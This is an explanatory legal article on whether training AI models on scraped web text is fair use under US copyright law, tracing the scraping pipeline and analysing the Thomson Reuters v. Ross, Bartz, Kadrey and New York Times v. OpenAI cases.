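# Whether AI training on web content is fair use, and why the answer does not settle who may control access to scraped data

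## What happens when a web page is scraped for AI training

In web scraping, a program called a crawler automatically requests pages from websites and saves what comes back. Search engines have built their indexes this way since the 1990s, and developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, now gather much of their training text the same way. Authors and publishers hold copyright in much of that text. By May 2025, dozens of lawsuits were pending in the United States, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). They centred on fair use, a rule of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

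An author gets copyright in an original work as soon as they write it down. The copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare adaptations such as translations. Anyone else who does any of these infringes the copyright unless the owner has given permission or an exception such as fair use applies. A licence is a form of permission, usually given for a fee and on conditions. Copyright covers the wording of a news article but not the facts in it, which anyone may report.

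The copyright owner is not always the party that runs the website. A newspaper normally owns what its staff write, but a freelancer may keep the copyright and license the article to the paper. On a platform such as Reddit, users write and own most of the content, while the company runs the site. Here, "publisher" means whoever runs a site and puts content on it, whether or not they own the copyright.

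### From the publisher's server to a dataset

To scrape a newspaper article, a crawler operator, which may be an AI developer or an outside organisation, requests the page from the newspaper's server. The request normally includes the crawler's name. OpenAI publishes the names of its crawlers: GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. The newspaper can give a named crawler instructions in a text file called robots.txt, but the file cannot enforce them, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026).

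No single American statute governs a scraper's request for a web page. *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, lists the traditional grounds for scraping lawsuits, including violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and breach of a user agreement. Atkinson's *In the Mood to Exclude* (2025) proposes reviving trespass to chattels, an old claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property, in this case a server.

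The server may then send the article, an error code, or a demand for a login or payment. If the crawler operator gets past such a barrier, computer-access law matters again, and so may section 1201 of the copyright statute, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

Saving the page creates a copy, and the copyright questions begin there. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that crawls the web and gives the results away, has one of the largest collections of such copies. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists files that include the pages themselves, their extracted text, the robots.txt files that the crawler found, and server replies other than normal pages. Scraped collections, including Common Crawl's, made up 82 per cent of the weighted training mix for GPT-3,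 OpenAI's 2020 model. A developer who trains on such an archive may never have contacted the newspaper.

Storage can raise privacy questions too, since scraped pages are full of personal details. *The Great Scrape*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that scraping conflicts with the core principles of privacy law.

The developer or whoever assembled the dataset then filters the pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, used automatic rules to discard unsuitable ones, and removed duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of crawls. Removing exact duplicates left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion.

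Nearly all of the drop comes from removing duplicates. An English-language article on an ordinary news site would probably have got through these steps and then faced further selection for quality. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which used Common Crawl data up to October 2025, had language models score each document on qualities such as factual accuracy, coherence and density of information. A competently edited news story should score well. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of duplicates, so the surviving copy could be a repost on another site rather than the newspaper's own.

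Cleaning strips out menus, "read more" links and like counts. Sometimes it also strips the author's name or the copyright notice, which may violate section 1202, a separate rule against removing such information. Developers then merge the web text with other collections and may deliberately repeat the parts they value most, so the article can appear in the final dataset several times.

Each of these operations makes copies. Most commenters to the U.S. Copyright Office accepted, or did not dispute, that this copying falls within the copyright owner's right of reproduction. Deleting the dataset after training does not undo the copying.

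### From the dataset to an answer

To train the model, the developer copies the dataset onto fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. The model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Software converts the article into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The training program compares this prediction with the token the reporter actually wrote and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In the Copyright Office's example, training on a Jane Austen sentence that begins "There are few people in England" makes "people" a more likely continuation of "there are few". These adjustments, repeated over an enormous number of examples, leave the model with general patterns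 of language and sometimes with exact passages.

Whether the batches themselves count as copies depends on how long they last. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that software loaded into memory long enough for a technician to view it was a copy. Another held in 2008 that television programming held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds was not. This may matter little for AI training, because the developer has already made more durable copies.

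It is harder to say whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. Google told the Copyright Office that they do not. The Office replied that when a model can produce a near-identical version of a work that nobody supplied in the prompt, the work must exist in the weights in some form. How often models do this is disputed. Meta cited a study that found a memorisation rate of about one per cent for one model. The Office noted that the model's training set had over 200 million documents, so even one per cent may not be trivial.

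The newspaper's article can also enter an AI product through retrieval when the model answers a question. When a user asks about the event, the system queries a search engine and retrieves the text of the top results, which the model uses to write its answer. Some developers instead copy articles into a database beforehand and search that. Both methods make new copies. When the system fetches the page live, the publisher gets another chance to refuse, though robots.txt may not be enough. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that said ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. OpenAI now states that the rules "may not apply" because a user initiates the fetch.

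| Step | Who acts | What happens to the article | Main legal questions in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Crawler operator | A crawler requests the page | Contract, computer-access law, trespass |
| Reply | Publisher or platform | The server sends the page or puts up a barrier | Computer-access law and section 1201, if the operator gets past a barrier |
| Storage | Crawler operator, dataset holder | The operator saves a copy | Copyright; privacy law for personal data |
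| Filtering and compiling | Dataset holder, developer | Further copies, some without the author's name | Copyright; section 1202 |
| Training | Developer | Temporary copies, and possibly passages kept in the weights | Copyright, chiefly fair use |
| Retrieval at answer time | Developer, at a user's request | A new fetch or a database copy | Copyright, and for a live fetch the access questions again |

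### The four fair-use factors

A developer whose copying would otherwise infringe relies mainly on fair use, and bears the burden of proving it. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to consider. In plain words, following the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use*, they are:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts look at what the defendant did with the work, and whether it was commercial. They are more likely to accept a transformative use, meaning one that adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, and does not substitute for the original.
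2. The nature of the work. Copying a novel or a song is harder to defend than copying a news item, and copying unpublished work is harder still.
3. The amount used. Taking a large part of a work counts against the defendant. Even so, courts have sometimes accepted the copying of whole works, and have sometimes rejected a small taking because it was the "heart" of the work.
4. The effect on the market. Courts ask whether the use costs the owner sales, and whether it would do substantial harm if it became widespread.

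The news article is factual, which helps the developer on the second fair use factor, but the developer copies all of it, which hurts on the third. Most of the dispute is over the first and fourth factors.

There is no formula for adding the factors up, and no number of words that is always safe to copy. Congress left the doctrine flexible on purpose. The House committee report printed with section 107 in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008) says that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and that the legislators did not want to freeze the doctrine during rapid technological change. Courts therefore decide case by case, and they consider each use separately. The Supreme Court said in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. A court could find that a developer's use of the article for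 training was fair but that reproducing it in a chatbot's answer was not.

The Copyright Office advises Congress and the courts on such questions but does not decide cases. Its report on training was still a pre-publication version in mid-2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*.

### What a ruling decides at each stage

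American courts have ruled on AI and scraping at three stages of a lawsuit, and a win at one stage can mean much less than a win at another.

Early in a lawsuit, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law would provide no remedy even if every fact alleged in the complaint were true. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors, the judge in 2023 called "nonsensical" the theory that Meta's language models were themselves infringing adaptations of the books. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could output anything close to their text. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), a case about image models, a judge in the same district let a similar theory proceed because the complaint contained different allegations about how the models worked. Because judges assume the alleged facts are true at this stage, neither ruling established what is inside a model.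 A dismissal can still end a claim for good. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) describes how a New York judge dismissed one novel theory in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* in December 2025, while the wider copyright dispute continued.

Summary judgment comes later, after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. If the facts that matter are undisputed, the judge applies the law to them and rules without a trial. The ruling depends on the evidence the parties in that case presented. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* makes this point about the two best-known decisions on training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the later ruling in *Kadrey*, both from June 2025. Better evidence of lost sales, for example, could lead to a different ruling on the same kind of training. Other judges may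 find a district court's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

On appeal, a higher court reviews the lower court's decision for legal errors, normally without hearing new evidence. Its reading of the law binds the district courts in its region, and a Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every court in the country. An appeal can follow a dismissal, a summary judgment or a trial. If an appeals court revives a dismissed claim, it has decided only that the plaintiff may try to prove it.

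### The older arrangement between sites and crawlers

For most of the web's history, there was little litigation between publishers and crawler operators. Operators fetched open pages without asking. Publishers who objected put an instruction in robots.txt, and the major crawlers mostly followed it, although people generally regarded the file as voluntary. Publishers also had good reason to allow crawling. OODA Loop's *The AI Scraping Fight That Could Change the Future of the Web* describes how, in Google's early years, sites that allowed crawling appeared in search results, which brought them readers and advertising revenue.

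When copyright owners sued over search engines, courts treated copying for indexing as fair use, according to *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF argues that AI training is the same kind of copying, but publishers disagree.

The instructions let a site allow or disallow access, but gave it no standard way to allow access only for some uses. In 2006, a group of publishers proposed the Automated Content Access Protocol, which would have let sites attach conditions, but it never spread widely, according to the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's column *AI Scraping and the Open Web* in Communications of the ACM. Perhaps few publishers minded while the main use was search.

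AI training removed much of what publishers got in return for being scraped. A chatbot can answer a reader's question from text that a newspaper paid for, and the reader may never visit the newspaper's site. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, complained of bots that "aren't returning any value to you". Server load also grew. EFF reports that site operators everywhere have seen a drastic rise in automated traffic and mostly attribute it to AI companies. Bots of all kinds made 35.5 per cent of web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1 per cent a year before, according to figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, cited in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

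Pages crawled with publishers' permission have also been used in ways those publishers did not expect. The oldest pages in *CuraWeb* date from crawls in 2013, when a publisher who admitted a crawler could hardly have had language models in mind. OpenAI now lets a site accept its search crawler and refuse its training crawler, which gives publishers back some choice over future visits. Many publishers have begun to block crawlers outright. MIT Media Lab's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* warns that logins and paywalls meant to stop AI companies will also shut out academics and journalists who use crawlers for research.

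The newspaper and the developer are therefore arguing about two things. The first is whether the developer may use its copy to train a model or answer a user. In the United States, that is mainly a question of fair use, and the claim belongs to the copyright owner. The second is whether anyone may obtain a copy from the newspaper's server when the newspaper has refused, set conditions or put up a barrier. That depends on contract law, computer-access law and section 1201, and in practice on whether the server sends the page.

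## How the fair-use test has been applied to AI training

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first American appeals court to decide whether copying text to train an AI system was fair use. It ruled against the AI company, Ross Intelligence. Fifteen months earlier, two trial judges in California had ruled for the AI companies on training with books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Ross had built a search tool to replace the database it copied from, while Anthropic and Meta had trained general-purpose language models. The judges still disagree about some of the law, mostly about which kinds of market harm a court may count.

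### What Ross copied

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription service that lawyers use to find court decisions. Nobody holds copyright in the decisions, but Westlaw's editors also write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a decision. Headnotes appear above the decision's text and link to the passages they describe. The editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the judge's language, but it has to make sense to somebody who has not read the decision.

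Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross. Lawyers typed questions in ordinary English, and Ross's software returned relevant passages from a collection of about ten million decisions, without writing any text of its own. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not generative AI.

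To train its software, Ross needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. It hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, because that was easy. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained the software on them, but did not show the headnotes to its customers.

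Thomson Reuters sued Ross in the District of Delaware in 2020. Ross closed the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit, but the case went on. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left the fair-use question for a jury. In February 2025 he revised that opinion and granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on part of its claim.

That part covered 2,243 headnotes. They were among 2,830 that Ross's own expert had identified, for which the memo questions closely resembled Westlaw's wording and differed significantly from the wording of the decisions. Bibas compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that the 2,243 had been copied. At the parties' request, he then asked the appeals court to decide, before any trial, whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair.

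### Whether copyright protected the headnotes at all

Copyright covers only original work, but the standard is low. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes how Bibas required only minimal creativity, which an editor can supply by distilling a decision into a headnote. The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were creative enough. Its reason, according to Markus Brinsa's commentary on the opinion, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), was that someone had to decide which points of law mattered and how to word them. The panel did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

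Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to be widely available, thinks both courts were wrong on this point. Its objection rests on the merger doctrine. When a fact or an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, a copyright in the wording would amount to a copyright in the fact or idea, so the law protects neither. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) argued that the headnotes consisted of verbatim copying from decisions and some basic paraphrase, with almost no creativity in any one of them. Bibas had written that there are many ways to express a point of law, which Authors Alliance said misunderstands the doctrine. The criticism has merit, because almost any sentence can be reworded, and merger will hardly ever apply if a judge asks only whether another wording exists. After the appeal, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*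 (2026) made the same criticism of the panel.

EFF, the digital-rights group, had argued in its brief to the court that the headnotes had no copyright or, if they did, that the copyright was "extraordinarily thin" and Ross's use was fair. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* quotes the brief.

Bibas kept only the 2,243 headnotes whose wording differed from that of the decisions, so the phrasing was the editors' own, which somewhat weakens the merger objection. But different phrasing is not necessarily creative, and an editor who must state a legal rule accurately in a sentence or two has few ways to word it. Most disputes over web text will not depend on this issue, because a news article or a long forum post is easily original enough for copyright, so a developer who copies one has to argue fair use from the start.

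### The four factors in Ross

On the first factor, purpose, Ross argued that its purpose in using the headnotes was different from Westlaw's. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, but Ross used them only in training, and its customers saw only public decisions. Many AI developers make the same argument.

According to Brinsa, the panel accepted that this intermediate step "arguably" made a slight difference. But it called Ross's use of the headnotes "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross used them to build a product that helps people find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for.

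The Supreme Court made a similar comparison in *Warhol*. Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed it to a magazine. The portrait looked quite different from the photograph, but both could illustrate a magazine story about Prince. The Court held that this shared purpose counted against the foundation.

Ross relied on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 decision that let Google scan millions of library books for a search engine that showed users short snippets. The Third Circuit panel distinguished that case because searching books serves a different purpose from reading them and can lead somebody to buy the book. Ross's tool, by contrast, sent nobody to Westlaw. According to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, Thomson Reuters had made the same point in its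 brief, arguing that copying of this kind might sometimes be fair, but not when the aim is a commercial substitute for the original.

Ross also cited software cases. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google copied part of the Java programming interface so that programmers could write for Android with commands they already knew. In the panel's reading, these companies had to copy to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect, or to make programs work together. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the panel wrote. Ross used the headnotes because they were faster, although it already had ten million free decisions from which it could have written its questions.

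Critics of the district ruling had complained that Bibas passed over the most relevant precedents. The law professor Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, pointed to cases in which courts allowed whole works to be copied for plagiarism detection, text analysis in digitised libraries and book search. In those cases, as in Ross's, the copies were used in a process and were not released for the public to read. The Third Circuit panel did address Google Books, which answers part of the complaint. Its reasoning would also explain the plagiarism case, because a plagiarism checker does not compete with student essays. The remaining objection is about how specifically a judge should describe Ross's purpose. It looks new if described as "teaching software to match questions to passages", but the same as Westlaw's if described as "legal research". The panel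 chose the broader description because legal research was what Ross was selling.

UpCodes republishes building codes online, including technical standards that a private body, ASTM, wrote and governments made part of the law. Five months earlier, in April 2026, the same court, the Third Circuit, had held that this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes copied the standards word for word, because it served the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is. Ross relied heavily on this decision at oral argument. But Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the ruling depended on ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market, and that Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm.

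The second factor, the nature of the work, tilted slightly towards Ross, since the headnotes were published and largely factual.

The third factor, the amount taken, went against Ross. Ross argued that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400 headnotes, roughly ten times the 2,243 in the ruling, so the figure most likely covers everything that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying, including headnotes still awaiting trial. The panel found that Ross had taken more than it needed, given that the decisions were free and its purpose was not transformative. It added that each headnote is a complete work in itself. A web scraper would face the same difficulty if it argued that one newspaper's articles are a tiny part of its dataset.

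On the fourth factor, market harm, much of the evidence against Ross came from the company itself. It advertised its service by comparison with Westlaw, at prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped the service would be a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Ross also argued that its copying would widen public access to the law and that a ruling against it would stall AI development, but its fair-use defence still failed.

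Reports conflict on whether the court also relied on a market for licensing training data. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports a holding that training is not fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. Brinsa reports only that Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* records that Thomson Reuters had argued both kinds of harm. Bibas had accepted both in 2025. At the start of her opinion, Montgomery-Reeves summarized the result and gave two reasons for it: Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw, and it used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She did not mention licensing there.

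The safer reading is therefore that market substitution decided the factor, since it was enough by itself. The difference matters a good deal in other cases, because few chatbots replace the works they were trained on, whereas many publishers now sell or hope to sell training licences. Mills's reading would make fair use hard to establish for nearly every unlicensed developer, which is a broad conclusion to draw from what the court called "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

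### What the ruling leaves open about generative models

The court's remark that Ross's software was not generative can help either side. Ross lost even though its software never showed users any of Thomson Reuters's text. A generative model sometimes reproduces passages from its training data, which weakens its developer's position on that point.

The developer of a general model has a stronger argument than Ross on the purpose factor. Ross's product served the same single purpose as Westlaw, whereas people use a chatbot to write code, translate letters, plan holidays and summarise documents, and no single book or article does all that. A court that applied the Third Circuit's method would have to decide which of the chatbot's uses to compare with the original. For a novelist, that use might be writing novels, and for a newspaper, answering questions about events.

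Whether copying is necessary for AI training is also an open question. Ross could have written its questions from judicial opinions it already had and was free to use. A language model developer can argue that no free substitute matches the breadth of the copyrighted web. Publishers will answer that developers can use public-domain text and buy licences for the rest. The Third Circuit did not have to decide how much worse the free alternative must be before copying becomes necessary.

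### Two rulings for training on books

In June 2025, two judges in the same federal district court in northern California granted summary judgment to AI companies on training. William Alsup ruled in *Bartz* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey*, two days apart.

Three authors brought *Bartz* over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned some of the books and downloaded others from pirate sites. Judge Alsup ruled against Anthropic over the pirated copies in its library, and the company later settled. But he found the training itself "exceedingly transformative". He assumed, as the authors contended, that the models retained compressed copies of their books. However, the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, which Alsup considered crucial. He compared the model to an aspiring writer who studies books in order to produce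 something different.

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, because people read the books for entertainment or education, while Llama could edit an email, translate a passage or write code. Experts who tried to make Llama reproduce the books got no more than about 50 words from any one book.

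Both judges held that the second factor favoured the authors, because novels and memoirs are expressive works. They accepted that copying whole books was reasonable for training.

| Factor | *Ross* (appeal, 2026) | *Bartz* (trial court, 2025) | *Kadrey* (trial court, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use: same purpose as Westlaw | For: exceedingly transformative | For: highly transformative |
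| Nature of the work | Slightly for: published, largely factual | Against: expressive books | Against: expressive books |
| Amount | Against: more than Ross needed | For: whole books reasonable for training | For: whole books reasonable for training |
| Market effect | Against: a direct substitute | For: rival books are not a harm that counts | For, on this record: no proof of dilution |
| Result on training | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use against these thirteen authors |

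Both California judges also rejected a claim for lost licence fees. The authors said that they could have sold Anthropic or Meta a licence to train, and that unlicensed training destroyed this market. The argument is circular, because whenever a court finds a use fair, the owner loses the fee for that use. If the lost fee counted as market harm, nearly every fair use would fail the fourth factor.

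A 1994 appeals decision, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, partly answers this circularity problem. Researchers at the oil company had photocopied journal articles for their own files. The court counted the lost licence fees against Texaco because publishers already had a workable system for selling such licences. Under that approach, a lost fee counts if the market is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Bibas took a similar view of training data in 2025, so the judges who had ruled on the point by then were split. Paid licensing has grown since Alsup and Chhabria rejected the *Texaco* argument, which makes the argument stronger now. It is still partly circular, since developers may buy a licence simply to avoid being sued.

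### Market dilution, premise by premise

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about market dilution. In ordinary market substitution, a new product replaces a particular work, as Ross's search tool replaced Westlaw for some law firms. Dilution is less direct. If someone uses a model to produce hundreds of romance novels, human novelists sell less because readers have limited time and money, even though none of the new novels copies a sentence or plot from an existing one.

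Chhabria thought this argument could often win. The authors in *Kadrey* had barely made it and had offered no evidence for it, so Meta won. He was blunt about why: they had made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record for the right one. As an argument against fair use, dilution needs five premises:

1. **The fourth factor covers harm from works that copy nothing from the original.** This was the real disagreement. Alsup said no. Copyright law exists to encourage original works, he reasoned, and not to protect authors from competition; if a school taught children to write well and they went on to write rival books, no author could complain. Chhabria said yes. Section 107 tells courts to consider the effect of the use on the market, without limiting the kind of effect, and the point of copyright is to preserve the incentive to create. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren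 failed because one person with a model can produce countless works in a tiny fraction of the time.

2. **Models trained on books let people produce competing books in very large numbers.** Alsup was willing to suppose an "explosion" of competing works, and thought it made no legal difference. Chhabria thought the premise plausible but wanted evidence of what Llama could do.

3. **Those books take sales from the originals.** Chhabria expected this to vary. AI-written mysteries would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie, he wrote, but they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Meta's expert had found no effect of Llama on sales of the plaintiffs' books, and the plaintiffs had nothing to set against that. Alsup never had to reach the question.

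4. **Copying the authors' books for training adds to the harm.** A model trained only on licensed and public-domain text might flood the market too. For Chhabria the relevant comparison was between the market when developers may copy such books freely and the market when they may not. This is probably the hardest premise to prove, since it calls for evidence about a model that nobody has built.

5. **The harm can outweigh a highly transformative purpose.** Chhabria thought it often would, because he treated market effect as the most important factor. Alsup's answer to the first premise meant that he had nothing to weigh.

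Sales figures won't persuade someone who rejects the first premise. Someone who accepts it must still assess the third and fourth, which are questions for economists. Good evidence could therefore change the result before Judge Chhabria and leave it unchanged before Judge Alsup.

*Ross* partly supports the first premise. The Third Circuit counted harm from a product whose output contained none of the copied text, so copying in the output cannot be the only thing that matters, at least in that circuit. But the harm came from one product that targeted one competitor and was built using that competitor's own editorial work. A court could easily accept that reasoning and still refuse to count the harm that large numbers of AI-generated novels do to the market in general.

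I think the strongest argument against dilution is that it gives authors a claim over style and genre, which copyright has never protected. A person can read a hundred thrillers and write another without owing their authors anything.

The reply is that the authors are suing over the copies the developer made for training, not over the new thrillers. The flood of new books matters only to whether a court should excuse those copies.

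### The Copyright Office's position

The U.S. Copyright Office had addressed dilution a month before the two rulings, in its May 2025 report on training. It acknowledged that the question was new, and took the position that Chhabria later adopted. The Office reasoned that the statute refers to any effect on the potential market, and that the speed and scale of AI output put markets for the same kind of work at serious risk. If thousands of AI-written romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer human-written ones.

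The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning that Alsup later relied on. It reasoned that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while a developer makes perfect copies that a model can process almost instantly.

The Office placed the purposes of AI training along a range, from training for research or for a closed system that cannot substitute for the originals, which most favours fair use, to training a model to produce outputs substantially similar to the works it learned from. The Office thought that training a general model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, but that training a model to make content for the same audience as the originals is at best modestly so. Ross shows that the type of system does not settle the matter, because it was a closed search tool that generated no content yet still substituted for Westlaw.

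The Office accepted lost licence fees as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to be feasible, which puts it closer to Bibas than to either California judge. It said that non-commercial research that keeps the works out of the model's outputs would probably be fair, but that commercial use of vast quantities of copyrighted work to make competing content, especially after illegal access, would go beyond the established limits of fair use.

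### How far Ross reaches

Copyright owners want courts to apply the Third Circuit's reasoning to chatbots. Kevin Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes this position in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The case for his view is that the Third Circuit asked what the finished product was for and declined to treat training as a separate and innocent purpose. That method does not depend on whether the software generates text.

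The Copyright Alliance (2026) made the wider argument in an October brief for the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. It argued that AI training has no transformative purpose, and that such a purpose would not decide the outcome anyway. It also argued that *Warhol* has undermined the older fair-use decisions that developers rely on, and that a robust market for training licences already exists. If a court accepts the first point, the reasoning in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* loses its basis, because both judges started from the view that the use was highly transformative.

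Sag (2026) took the opposite side in the same litigation. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, he argued that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. He also argued that a licence bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not establish a broader market. He called dilution a speculative, collective harm that fits badly with rights belonging to individual authors. He did not rule out every harm from outputs that do not copy, however, and allowed that "indirect expressive substitution" might count in appropriate circumstances.

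Sag would also judge transformativeness by what a model produces under realistic conditions. That test is hard to reconcile with *Ross*, where the outputs were public decisions and the company still lost. The New York court hearing the OpenAI cases is outside the Third Circuit, so it may choose between the two approaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test how far the Third Circuit's reasoning extends almost immediately.

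Ross asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*. Ross's lawyers say they will petition the Supreme Court, which accepts only a small fraction of petitions. Unless it takes this case and reverses, the ruling stays binding in the Third Circuit.

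## News articles and other open web text: the case against OpenAI

Lawyers pay for Westlaw and readers buy novels, so the judges in *Ross*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* could ask whether anyone had lost sales to an AI product. Much of the web is free to read. A news site may rely on advertising, or on subscriptions that readers take out after a few free articles, and Wikipedia relies on donations. All of these depend on visits, so a chatbot that draws visitors away can reduce a site's income even if no existing customer cancels.

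The news publishers suing OpenAI cite figures from Cloudflare's chief executive on how few visitors crawlers send back to sites. In 2015 Google fetched two pages for every visitor it sent to a site. By June 2025 it fetched 18, and OpenAI fetched 1,500, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The ratios do not show how many readers a site has lost, since a company can crawl heavily without drawing anyone away. But heavy crawling still costs the site money. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, showing that bots linked to AI training make up nearly a third of the site's most bandwidth-intensive traffic.

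News also loses value quickly. A report on a storm is worth most on the day of the storm, but a model trained before then contains nothing about it, so a chatbot has to fetch the report to answer a question about the storm. News is also full of facts, which copyright does not protect. Some of the articles in the New York case contain little else. OpenAI's lawyers picked out the sports results for 13 July 1941 and the Colorado snow totals for a day in October 2023.

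### Who sued, and over what

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 a federal panel combined a dozen similar lawsuits, some by book authors, and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The combined case is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Besides the Times, the news plaintiffs are the publishers of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and six other papers; the Center for Investigative Reporting, which runs Mother Jones; The Intercept; and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag.

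In April 2025, Judge Stein let the main copyright claims go forward and dismissed the unfair-competition claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). In December 2025, he also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim about robots.txt.

The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI answers that the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million of these to its training data. The Times alone lists just over six million articles, dated from 1928 to 2024. The Times and the Daily News group want the court to rule now only on close matches and leave the rest to a jury. An article counts as a close match if 80 per cent of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words.

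OpenAI got the articles in several ways. Many came through Common Crawl. Another 1.8 million were in a research collection of Times articles from 1987 to 2007, which OpenAI obtained from the Linguistic Data Consortium under a licence that allowed only non-commercial work. For those articles, the publishers can cite the licence terms as well as copyright.

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment. The publishers want him to find liability at each stage of copying: acquiring the articles, training on them, fetching them to answer questions, producing outputs, and a fifth stage that is redacted in the public version of their brief. OpenAI wants a ruling that its training and retrieval were lawful. The Authors Guild and other book plaintiffs filed a separate motion, which partly concerns pirated books.

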